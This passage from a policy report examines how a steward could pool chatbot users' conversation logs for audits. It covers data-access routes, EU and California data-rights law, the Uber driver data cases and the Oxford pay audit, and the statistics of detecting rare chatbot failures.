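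Shared links are a poor substitute for whole histories, however. ShareChat gives a count of users only for Perplexity. For the other services, nobody could connect a user's conversation in March to the same user's conversation in May, or work out what share of users had ever received dangerous advice. People also choose what to publish, and the *sharetrawl* page warns that they favor what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Providers can restrict access to shared conversations at any time, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an option that had let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations.

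### Gateways

WildChat, the public dataset of recorded conversations, was collected through a gateway to OpenAI's models. Yan and colleagues count 3.2 million conversations from 1.8 million users, or fewer than two per user, compared with about 460 per user in InVivoGPT. WildChat's conversations are also shorter, averaging 1.6 exchanges against about six in InVivoGPT. A gateway can evidently attract many people, but most of them use it only briefly.

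The operator of a gateway keeps the log, so users can't alter it afterwards, and writes any system prompt, so the prompt is no longer missing from the record. But the log covers a different product from the ordinary app, because a gateway reaches the model through the company's programming interface and bypasses the app's memory, filters and standing instructions. Amani and colleagues found that this can change how a system behaves. In the donated records, Grok and DeepSeek sent several search queries at once, but through the programming interface they sent one at a time. Karnam and colleagues add that people may behave differently when they know that a research service is recording them.

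Gateways are also expensive, because the steward pays for every reply. Even at one cent per conversation, two million conversations a month would cost $20,000. The provider could raise its prices or close the steward's account.

| Route | How much history arrives | Can the member alter it? | How the provider can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account export | Nearly all, except deleted chats | Easily | Drop fields or change the format |
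| Access request | Nearly all, perhaps with flags and stored notes | Easily, if she receives the reply first | Stall, refuse or send only part |
| Portability request | Her messages, and arguably the answers | No, if the company sends it directly | Argue that the right excludes answers |
| Browser extension | Chats on a computer after she installs it | With some skill | Redesign the website or threaten to sue |
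| Share link | One conversation at a time | Hardly, but she can hide context | Restrict or remove sharing |
| Gateway | Only what she types into the gateway | No, but she can stage questions | Raise prices or close the account |

Exports look like the best main source for the 20,000-member pool. Share links could be used to check that the exports are genuine, and occasional access requests could be made for fields that the exports omit.

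### Who runs the existing collections

No body with a fiduciary duty of loyalty to contributors runs WildChat, InVivoGPT, ShareChat or sharetrawl, and contributors don't elect the people in charge. Researchers built the first three, and the maintainers of sharetrawl decide by hand who gets access. The people in these collections still have some protection. Ethics boards approved the work on InVivoGPT and ShareChat. Karnam and colleagues obtained explicit consent, do not share the records with third parties, and will delete them within three years of finishing the project. Anyone who finds their own conversation in sharetrawl can ask the maintainers to remove it.

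The existing permissions would also hinder an audit. An outside auditor is a third party, so InVivoGPT's donors would have to consent again, and the records might no longer exist if a regulator wanted to recheck the evidence some years later. The licence for sharetrawl allows only non-commercial use, which could exclude an auditing firm that charges a fee. A steward would have to ask members for permissions suited to auditing when they join.

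### Filing requests for thousands of members

In both the EU and California, a steward can file access requests for thousands of members if it acts as their agent. Each request is still the individual member's, and the provider can insist on checking every one.

Delacroix and Lawrence doubted in 2019 that the GDPR let people delegate this right. But under 2023 guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, people can make requests through a representative or an online portal, and national law determines the form of authorisation. The steward would collect a signed mandate from each member and send the requests in the members' names, so it wouldn't need to own their rights. However, the same guidance allows a company that doubts a portal's security to send the data to the member instead. The steward would then have to persuade 20,000 people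 to forward a file, and many would not bother.

If the provider refuses, members can use Article 80, which would let a single non-profit take several hundred refusals to a regulator or a court together. To qualify, the non-profit must have objectives in the public interest and be active in protecting people's data rights. A steward that expects refusals should write data protection into its statutes alongside auditing, or find a partner that already qualifies.

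California's privacy law expressly lets residents use authorised agents. A resident can give an agent signed permission to request her data, and the company may ask her to confirm this or verify her identity. The company has 45 days to respond and can take another 45. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, launched an app called Permission Slip in 2023 that uses these rules to tell companies to delete people's data or stop selling it.

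In California, an authorised agent may use a person's information only to fulfil that person's request, verify their identity or prevent fraud. A steward that obtained someone's chat history as their agent would therefore need them to donate it separately before adding it to the pool. California also doesn't require companies to answer the same person more than twice in twelve months. In the EU, repetition can count towards a request being excessive. Neither system suits monthly measurement, so the steward would probably make access requests once or twice a year and rely on exports in between.

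### The proposed limit on access requests

A member in the EU does not currently have to say why she wants her data. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a dentist had to give a patient who suspected mistakes in the treatment a first copy of the records free of charge, whatever the patient's reason for asking. The Verfassungsblog article therefore describes the right as "motive-blind". A member can ask for her chat history to give it to an auditor, and the provider can't refuse for that reason.

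Companies may refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and the Court accepts that this includes abusive ones. In January 2025, in the case of a man who had sent 77 complaints to the Austrian regulator, it held that a large number of complaints is not excessive without proof of abusive intent. In September 2025, the Court's Advocate General advised that even a first request can be excessive if the company proves such intent. That case began when a man signed up for an optician's newsletter and requested his data soon afterwards. Neither position should be an obstacle for 20,000 people who each make one request and want to read the reply.

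The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let a company treat an access request as excessive if the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Mahieu points out in the Verfassungsblog article that the clause has two readings. It might prohibit only requests that are already abusive, which would change little, or it might make every request with a purpose other than data protection abusive, which would contradict the ruling on dental records.

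He also calls the second reading unworkable, because a company can't know what someone intends and people could falsely claim a data protection purpose. That may be true of individuals, but it wouldn't help a steward much, because its statutes, consent forms and website would all show that it collects records for audits. The steward could argue that checking how a chatbot uses a member's medical history is a matter of data protection. That is plausible for an audit of the chatbot's memory, but weaker for an audit of whether its medical advice is sound.

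The Commission's recitals, which explain the proposal but can't restrict rights on their own, would go further. They describe "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests as excessive and lower the burden of proof for companies. Mahieu objects that people can't specify data they don't know a company has. A pool would handle this problem better than an individual, because once some members had received full replies, the steward would know which fields existed and could write a precise request template for everyone else.

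The campaign group EDRi (2026) warns that companies could use the new grounds to refuse, delay or charge for requests. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. The study concluded that workers might have to write more specific requests, contest refusals or seek legal help to get the same information. It was a legal thought experiment, so it identifies arguments companies would gain but does not show that judges would accept them.

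The member states have moved towards judging requests by their intent. In the June 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, the recital appears to drop the passage about other purposes, the lower burden of proof and the rule against broad requests. It treats a request as excessive if the company can demonstrate abusive intent, and adds that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. This would be much safer for a steward. The position the member states adopted in October may differ. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler* that EDRi welcomed some of the member states' corrections but maintained its main criticisms.

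Two of the draft's examples of abuse could still affect a pool. One is a request intended to harm a judicial procedure, which a provider might invoke against members who were suing it. The other, which is also in the Commission's text, is an offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. A steward that sent 20,000 requests and offered to drop them if the provider let an auditor in would closely fit that description.

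The European Parliament has no agreed text to compare with these two. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft report that would strengthen privacy protections and roll back some measures meant to ease compliance. According to Alexandersson, members have since tabled 1,840 amendments, some to strengthen people's rights and others to weaken them further.

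Even the Commission's version would not forbid export buttons, and providers might keep them because customers like them. But a provider with stronger grounds for refusing access requests would have less reason to keep search results or ratings in its exports, since members would find it harder to demand those fields if they were left out.

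## What happened when drivers pooled their data

Ride-hailing drivers offer the closest working precedent for a data pool that supports an audit. Hundreds of them used access requests to get their records from Uber, and 258 let university researchers analyse the records to find out how a new algorithm had affected their pay. This followed more than three years of litigation, and Uber disputes the findings.

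### The Uber and Ola cases

Uber's software decides which driver gets a trip and what the trip pays. It can also flag drivers for fraud, and they may then lose their accounts. Drivers see little of the data behind these decisions. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit run by the former Uber driver James Farrar, wanted to pool drivers' records in a data trust. According to Brave New Europe's *The legal battle for Uber drivers’ data rights*, the non-profit hoped to work out how the algorithms affected pay and conditions, and to use the results in collective bargaining.

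In July 2020 a group of mostly British drivers, backed by Worker Info Exchange and their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union, began legal action against Uber. They brought the case in Amsterdam because Uber controls their data from the Netherlands. Fortune (2020) pointed out that hardly anyone had yet tested the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Drivers also sued Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain.

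In March 2021, the district court granted part of the drivers' request. According to the ADCU union's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*, Uber had to reveal the data behind its fraud allegations against two drivers, and to give drivers their rating for each trip without identifying the passengers. Ola had to disclose the "fraud probability" score and "earnings profile" it kept on each driver and used to allocate work. But the court let Uber blur the places where trips began and ended, and it expected drivers to specify more precisely which data they wanted. According to Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands*, the court also awarded no damages and did not accept that Uber had suspended drivers without human input.

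The court rejected Uber's argument that drivers who acted together to get their data were abusing their rights. The safer reading of the ruling is that a plan to pool data does not make a request for it abusive, which is still useful to a steward. The ADCU goes further and claims that the court confirmed the right of unions and other third parties to set up a data trust, but it was on the winning side of the case.

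On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases in which, according to the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the drivers got most of the information they had asked for. Six drivers had asked Uber for their data and for an explanation of how it matched drivers to trips, set prices and calculated ratings. Uber had sent them only a general description in PDF format. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, the court gave Uber one month to comply or face a penalty, and held that a PDF is not a machine-readable format. Three more drivers won a similar case against Ola.

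The remaining case involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the court found the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Staff in Kraków had made the decisions remotely, nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that the reviewers were qualified. Turki notes that this finding covered three of the four drivers. Both companies also argued that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets, which the court called disproportionate compared with the harm to the drivers.

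An Uber spokesperson replied that the rulings concerned only "a few specific drivers" who had lost their accounts between 2018 and 2020. The orders did apply only to those drivers, but *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* describes the cases as strategic litigation, in which organisers pick a few claimants to establish a rule that others can use.

### What Uber then disclosed

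Uber did not give the drivers the explanation they had won. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* reports that two of them received more detail about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed. Uber sent nothing useful about the profiling, the factors the software had considered or how it had weighed them. In October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record, confirms the ruling and the amount.

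The penalty was €4,000 a day, so €584,000 amounts to 146 days of refusal. A full year would have cost Uber about €1.5 million. Fortune put Uber's net revenue for 2019 at around $14 billion. The judge thought the uncapped penalties could be enough of an incentive, but also that Uber might be holding back on purpose to avoid revealing how its business worked.

Drivers had more success with raw records. Uber's replies to access requests typically contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of its internal systems, about 35 of them spreadsheets. These files made an audit possible without the explanation Uber had withheld.

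### The Oxford audit

Until early 2023, an Uber fare in London depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed 25% of it. Uber then switched to "dynamic pricing", in which it calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, so its cut varies from trip to trip. The app stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and Uber banned drivers from asking them, but the replies to access requests still included the fare.

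Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used these replies to compare pay before and after the change. They worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years and analysed over 1.5 million trips that 258 British drivers made between 2016 and 2024. Each driver signed an affidavit that let the organisation make requests and receive the replies on the driver's behalf, so drivers didn't have to forward any files. Legally, this was closer to agency than to a trust. Under the plan reported in Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* (2021), drivers would instead get their data first and then decide whether to join a trust.

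The raw files were first cleaned up in Worker Info Exchange's office, on a dedicated laptop that only a senior member of staff could access. Software then removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code. Worker Info Exchange could still trace a code back to a driver, but the researchers could not.

Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure, and one of their concerns was the definition of working time. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal had also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for a trip. Between 2020 and 2024, average pay was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, both before fuel, insurance and other costs. An auditor using Uber's definition would therefore have reported almost twice the hourly pay of one using the tribunal's.

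| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average cut of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's cut from the median driver | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after it. The last row compares longer periods and leaves out Uber's other costs.

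Uber's average cut did not change, as the company had always maintained, but its cut varied widely from trip to trip. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be larger on expensive trips, so it could keep more money per hour without raising its average percentage. Drivers would not see this pattern in the weekly average that Uber began to show them around the end of 2024.

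Binns and colleagues also followed the 114 drivers whose records covered the full year before the change and the full year after it. Hourly pay fell for 93 and rose for 21. This is probably the most useful comparison in the study because it excludes newcomers, whose higher pay had pulled up the overall average.

The evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker. The researchers trained a model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted pay in another, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored minus 54 for 2023. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, which suggests that pay that year had not broken completely with the past. A very negative score can also arise when the meaning of a data field changes.

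One field in Uber's files, the "original fare", did change. From February 2022 it no longer matched what passengers had paid, and a year later it matched again. The researchers found this by checking the figures with drivers and passengers, and had to leave that year out of their analysis of Uber's cut. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* dates Uber's move to variable commissions in Britain to 2022, so the missing year may include the start of that move.

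### Uber's response and a new lawsuit

In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, an Uber spokesperson said the company did not recognise the study's figures. Uber called some of the study's claims "totally false", and said that drivers see what they could earn from a trip before they accept it and that Uber's average cut had been stable for several years. The study also found that the average cut had been stable. Uber has the records of every British trip and could publish the full distribution if the study's sample were misleading.

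The sample may not represent Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, because those who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more trouble with the company than others. Some 58% of participants were under 40, compared with 52% of Uber drivers in a 2019 study co-written by an Uber employee and 32% of all private-hire drivers according to London's transport regulator. The study also can't separate the algorithm's effect on hourly pay from other changes at the time, such as an influx of new drivers. This doesn't affect its finding that Uber's cut began to vary from trip to trip, which follows directly from the pricing rules.

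Worker Info Exchange's role could also raise doubts. The BBC reported that it commissioned the study, but Binns and colleagues describe a partnership and say an Oxford research programme funded their work. Either way, the organisation that supplied the data was campaigning against the company under audit. The researchers published their code and data, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis but can't use them to check how drivers came to be included.

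The campaign returned to court in September 2026, when Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven European countries. The organisation claims that dynamic pay has cost affected British drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, 2026). It also alleges that Uber sets pay by solely automated decisions and unlawfully trained its algorithm on drivers' past data (MLex, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm*, 2026). Uber rejects the allegations. The Oxford audit can't confirm or refute the £5,300 figure, because its main comparison starts in 2022 and does not isolate the cause of the fall in pay.

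### Tools that workers run themselves

Drivers in the United States can't rely on the GDPR, so organisers there have collected records through tools that drivers connect to their accounts. *FairFare* (2025), by Dana Calacci and colleagues, describes a tool built to measure Uber's share of fares. Organisers campaigning for a transparency bill in Colorado recruited 45 drivers, who shared data on 76,625 rides between January 2017 and November 2024. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers earned $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips. Base pay was about 55% of the price. Uber did not necessarily keep the rest, because taxes and other charges can come out of a fare.

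The data covered about 1,700 rides per driver, but 45 drivers are too few to represent a whole state. The researchers also had to guess when Uber had changed its pricing, because the company does not publish dates for each region. Binns and colleagues report that the project still influenced the bill. Colorado now requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it. Campaigning for disclosure requires less precise evidence than establishing that a company broke the law.

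Calacci had earlier built the Shipt Calculator with worker groups at Shipt, an American delivery service. After the company introduced a new pay algorithm, workers used the tool to share their pay records and see the combined results. The effects differed between workers, much as they later did in the Oxford study. A worker whose pay had fallen could not have told from his own records whether the algorithm had cut everyone's pay or only his.

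### The Driver's Seat Cooperative

The Driver's Seat Cooperative, founded in the United States in 2019, tried to fund its data pool by selling data. Ride-hailing and delivery workers owned the cooperative and recorded their hours and earnings in its app. The DRK Foundation, a philanthropic backer, describes a model in which the cooperative uses the data to advise drivers on how to earn more and sells data to local and state governments for planning and enforcement. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports that the app was free for drivers and that the cooperative sold aggregate data to municipalities. *Driver's Seat Cooperative Is Changing The Way RideShare Drivers Drive* (Wheeler, 2020) describes a plan to share any profits with the drivers.

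This gave drivers a reason to keep using the app even if no audit ever took place. It would be hard to give contributors to a chatbot pool a similar reason. City governments were also a natural market for the drivers' data because they manage roads and regulate taxis, but they have no comparable use for summaries of chatbot conversations. It is hard to establish what became of the cooperative. Its backers describe the model but not its results, so their accounts are no evidence that cities bought enough data to sustain it.

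### The same cases under weaker rights

In their European Trade Union Institute study of the Digital Omnibus, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec considered how the drivers' cases might have gone under the proposed changes.

In the access case, Uber could have argued that the six drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute and were therefore not protecting their data. The 2021 court easily rejected a similar argument, but the proposed limit on access requests would have given Uber a text to cite. Uber could also have cited Worker Info Exchange's public plans for bargaining as evidence that the drivers had a purpose other than protecting their data.

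The case about closed accounts depends on a different rule. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, with an exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, a company has a weaker claim to this exception if a person could have made the decision just as well. Turki explains that under the proposal this would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. Uber could then have admitted that software closed the accounts and argued that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection. Drivers might still have been entitled to ask for a human review, but they would have found it harder to show that the original decision was unlawful.

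Platform workers may gain other rights in the meantime under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which has no equivalent for chatbot users. It requires companies to tell workers and their representatives about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so a day before the deadline.

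### How far chatbot users resemble drivers

Drivers had money at stake, and the organisation asking for their data had also fought their legal cases. Even so, only 258 took part, about one in 400 of Britain's Uber drivers. At that rate, the hypothetical pool would need a chatbot with nearly eight million users to reach 20,000 members. The largest chatbots have far more users than that, but those users have no union and no workplace where an organiser could find them, and most have no reason to think the chatbot has left them worse off.

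A steward might do better to start with existing organisations. For example, an association for people who take blood thinners has members with a direct interest in whether chatbots warn about ibuprofen. Starting there would also make measurement easier. Drivers could agree on pounds per hour once they had settled what counts as an hour, but a shared measure is harder to find for chatbots because people use them for everything from recipes to legal letters. Whether an answer mentioned a particular drug interaction is close to a yes-or-no question.

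Privacy is a harder problem. Trip records are sensitive because they can show where a driver was over nearly a decade, but the Oxford researchers could delete names and most other personal fields and still calculate hourly pay. An auditor who deleted the mention of warfarin from a member's history could no longer tell that the advice about ibuprofen was dangerous.

Chatbot users are also in a different legal position. Uber had to explain its software because the software made decisions that determined people's income. An answer about a painkiller, even a bad one, isn't a decision about the user in that sense. Chatbot users can still request their records, but they probably can't use the drivers' victory to demand an explanation of how the model produced an answer. A user whose account the provider had closed automatically might have a better claim.

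Chatbot users have one advantage over the drivers, who needed an access request to find out what passengers had paid. They can usually export both their questions and the answers, so a steward could start auditing the answers without waiting for a court.

Much of the drivers' practical experience applies to other audits. A specialist body can handle the data requests and hold the raw files, so that researchers receive only what they need. Members can check whether a field means what its label suggests, which is how the Oxford team noticed the change in the fare. Following the same people through a change in the system can reveal losses that don't show up in an overall average.

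The pool would have to collect early, though. The Oxford comparison was possible because Uber still held trip records from years before it changed the algorithm. Chatbot users can delete their conversations, and a provider can replace a model within months. If a steward waited for complaints about a new version before asking for exports, many members might no longer have the old answers to compare.

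## What pooled logs can measure

An auditor who receives a pool's conversations can count how often something goes wrong in them. Whether that count applies to people outside the pool depends on who joined, how many conversations each person shared and which details were kept in the export. Researchers working with existing collections have had problems with all three.

### The AI Observatory

According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), Anka Reuel, Shayne Longpre and colleagues built the AI Observatory from 24,521 conversations from seven sources, including WildChat, publicly shared chats with Grok, and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. The conversations involved about 5,000 people and 52 model versions between 2023 and 2025. The researchers labelled them for 145 features, such as topic, style of interaction and sensitive content. They publish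 the labels but not the conversations, so an auditor could count health questions but couldn't read an answer about ibuprofen to check whether it was safe.

The best-known result is about what companies leave out of their reports. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), one of Anthropic's studies of how people use Claude at work, describes a filter that keeps a conversation only if Claude judges that it "possibly" involves an occupational task. A woman's question about painkillers for her sore knee would probably be removed. When the Observatory's researchers reproduced Anthropic's work-focused method on their own collection, it removed 48% of the conversations. Health or relationships came up in 44.2% of the removed conversations, compared with 31.2% in Anthropic's analysis. The figures were 27.5% and 5.66% for harassment and hate, and 16.7% and 2.4% for sexual content.

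This doesn't show that Anthropic misreported anything. A study of the economy can reasonably focus on work, and Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions. Its January 2026 report also counted personal and educational use separately, and classed 46% of Claude.ai conversations as work-related. But it is misleading to treat a report on work as a picture of all use, or to compare reports that measure different things. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several such reports. OpenAI found that more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, while Anthropic put personal use at 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. The first figure is a share of messages and the second is a share of conversations, and they come from different products and years.

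The Observatory applies one set of labels to every model, which removes part of this problem. Its researchers found more coding in conversations with Anthropic's models, more homework with ChatGPT, more roleplay with Gemini, and more news and politics with Grok, where misinformation was also concentrated. But one of the seven sources consists entirely of Grok chats that people had shared. If people are more likely to share a political argument than a recipe, part of the difference between Grok and the others comes from what people share, and uniform labels can't correct for that.

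People may also withhold sensitive conversations, and the collection's 24,521 conversations are a tiny number compared with what companies hold. They cover 52 models, an average of about 470 conversations per model. The collection is therefore better suited to studying broadly what people do with chatbots than to finding one dangerous answer from one version of one model.

### From donated transcripts to usable ones

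Filtering can remove most of a pool of logs. *When Chatbots Accommodate*, an audit of AI companions by Chu, Wu and colleagues, started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. To study how the chatbots respond to people in distress, the researchers removed roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity and transcripts too short to contain a meaningful exchange, which left 145. This filtering removed only 10 of the 57 Replika transcripts but cut the Character.AI transcripts from 496 to 98. The researchers also lacked the personas' settings, so they could not tell whether a cold reply came from the company's model or from a character that a user had designed to be cold.

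Half of the 47 remaining Replika transcripts had 30 turns or fewer, but the average was 564 because a few people had donated very long ones. An average over all 26,492 turns would mostly describe those few people's conversations. Chu and colleagues therefore based their analysis of Replika on the 47 transcripts rather than on individual turns.

The researchers also ran a controlled study in which 110 people talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot every week for four weeks. The GPT-4.1 chatbot tended to give advice, Replika asked questions and offered warmth, and Character.AI had no dominant style. The researchers treat these as differences between datasets because the participants and collection methods varied along with the products. The change within the GPT-4.1 group is easier to interpret. Over the four weeks, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

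An AI model did the labelling. Comparing its labels with those of two human annotators revealed that it caught only 29% to 34% of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere, though it was usually right when it did apply that label. The audit's figures for such replies are therefore minimums.

### Looking for a rare failure

The hypothetical pool has 20,000 members who each have 100 conversations a month. Many would probably share only a few chats or a complaint. If 5% of members share full logs, those 1,000 people give the auditor 100,000 conversations a month.

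Suppose the chatbot makes a particular dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 conversations. The auditor should expect one example a month on average, but in some months there will be two or three and in others none. If p is the chance of the mistake in one conversation, then 1 − p is the chance that it doesn't happen, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that it doesn't happen in any of n conversations. The chance of at least one example is therefore:

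1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot makes a particular mistake in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and the pool collects 100,000 conversations a month, an auditor has about a 63% chance of finding the mistake at least once in a month's logs. The auditor would find nothing in more than one month out of three, even though the chatbot was making the mistake all along. Three months of logs would raise the chance to 95%.

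An auditor who finds no examples of a mistake can still calculate how common it could be. By convention, the upper limit is the rate p at which n conversations would have had only a 5% chance of containing no examples, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If a month of 100,000 conversations contains no examples, the upper limit is 3 in 100,000.

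OpenAI reported 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, so even a mistake in 3 of every 100,000 messages would have happened 540,000 times a week.

The relevant sample is also smaller than the total number of conversations. If one conversation in thirteen concerns health, the auditor has about 7,700 health conversations. If none of them contains a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 39 in 100,000. Perhaps 20 of the health conversations would involve both a blood thinner and a painkiller. Even if all 20 answers included the warning, the chatbot could still be omitting it about 14% of the time.

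These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If a classifier caught only 30% of them, roughly the share that the companion audit's model caught in its hardest category, the chance of finding the one-in-100,000 mistake in a month would fall from 63% to 26%. The upper limit on the failure rate after a month with no detected failures would rise to 10 in 100,000. A classifier that wrongly flagged one safe conversation in 1,000 would also produce about 100 false alarms a month, and a pharmacist would have to read every flagged conversation to find any real mistake.

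### Many conversations from the same person

Both formulas assume that the 100,000 conversations are independent. But the conversations come from 1,000 people, and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. A member who takes warfarin will keep asking questions where warfarin matters. Another may have told the chatbot to keep its answers short, which could remove the warnings from all of them.

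Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per member, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike two conversations from the same member are than two from different members, on whatever outcome the auditor is counting. If ρ is 0, knowing who wrote a conversation doesn't help predict its outcome. If ρ is 1, all of a member's conversations have the same outcome, so 100 of them contain no more information than one.

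With 100 conversations per member and ρ at 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. Dividing the 100,000 conversations by 5.95 gives an effective sample of about 16,800. The upper limit on the failure rate after a month with no observed failures becomes roughly 18 in 100,000, six times the earlier figure. The 0.05 is an assumption. An auditor could estimate ρ for common problems, but very rare failures provide too few examples to estimate it.

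| Who shares | Conversations | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper limit if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members, 100 each | 100,000 | 5.95 | 16,800 | 18 in 100,000 |
| 20,000 members, 5 each | 100,000 | 1.2 | 83,300 | 3.6 in 100,000 |
| 20,000 members, 100 each | 2,000,000 | 5.95 | 336,000 | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 members, 1 each | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 300 in 100,000 |

For the same number of conversations, a steward learns far more from many members who share a little than from a few who share everything. A pool may need many members anyway to collect enough conversations. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* describes an opt-in panel of 73,852 Americans who shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year. Its published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, or about 52 per adult a year. At that rate, 1,000 members would need nearly two years to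 supply 100,000 conversations, while 20,000 members would supply about 87,000 in a month.

However, with only five conversations from each member, an auditor would usually miss the one from March in which the woman mentioned her warfarin. A sensible steward might ask everyone for a small random selection of conversations, to estimate how common a problem is, and ask a smaller group for full histories, to find failures that depend on earlier conversations.

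Some researchers avoid clustering by discarding data. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) started with a public collection of 7,125 conversations and kept at most one eligible conversation from each participant, which left 1,384. Its eligibility rules also excluded self-harm and high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests, partly because specialists would have had to check the answers. That was reasonable for a study of how context changes answers, but an auditor of health advice would need the excluded medical conversations. It is better to keep all the conversations and widen the margins of error to allow for repeated users.

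### What clustering and missing fields do to real logs

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people give up when a chatbot refuses a request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Using logs from 15 models, Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Some models appeared in more than one set of logs, and 13 combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

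One of those six, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave an odd result, in that refusals appeared to make people 8.2 points more likely to continue. Kireyev traced this to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. The 95% confidence interval ran from −5.9 to +22.2, a width of 28 points, even though the analysis drew on nearly 30,000 conversations. Kireyev included a model only if its interval would be at most 12 points wide when every conversation was treated as independent. Grouping the conversations by user therefore more than doubled the interval's width, which corresponds to a design effect of at least 5.5, close to the 5.95 in the invented pool.

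Kireyev could do this only where the logs identified users. WildChat's hashed IP addresses served as rough user identifiers. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so Kireyev grouped near-duplicate requests instead. This method detects a person who pastes the same text repeatedly, but not one who rewords the request. A steward who removed every identifier to protect privacy would create the same problem. Giving each member a random code would avoid it.

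An audit depends on which model versions are in the log as much as on which users are. A name like "GPT-4" can refer to different models at different times, and an auditor who mixed them might report an average that described none of them. WildChat records the exact version, which let Kireyev analyse three dated releases of GPT-4 separately. If a log has only the general name, the auditor can still use the time of each message to work out which version was probably running. Without the exact version or the time, the auditor can't compare the chatbot before and after an update. Settings can cause similar confusion. Visitors to the LMSYS site could adjust how random the model's answers were, but the log doesn't include what they chose.

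Collections also differ in which fields they keep. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined how users respond to checkable claims in 98,007 conversations from ShareChat and WildChat, but left out Claude because its records did not fit the method used for the other chatbots. To compare providers, a steward would have to choose a common set of fields before collecting any data.

Cleaning pooled logs can remove evidence that auditors need. The public version of WildChat omits conversations that a moderation filter flagged. These contained most of the refusals Kireyev needed, so the study used a restricted version. The *sharetrawl* page warns that public collections lag behind live use by six to twelve months and often redact harmful output. A pool built for audits should keep flagged and harmful material under tight access rules instead of deleting it.

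Labelling the logs with an AI model is cheap. Kireyev paid about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations to have a model identify refusals, and at that rate a month of the pool's logs would cost about $30. Missing drug warnings are harder to spot than refusals, and most of a health audit's budget would go to the people who check the labels.

### Who joins

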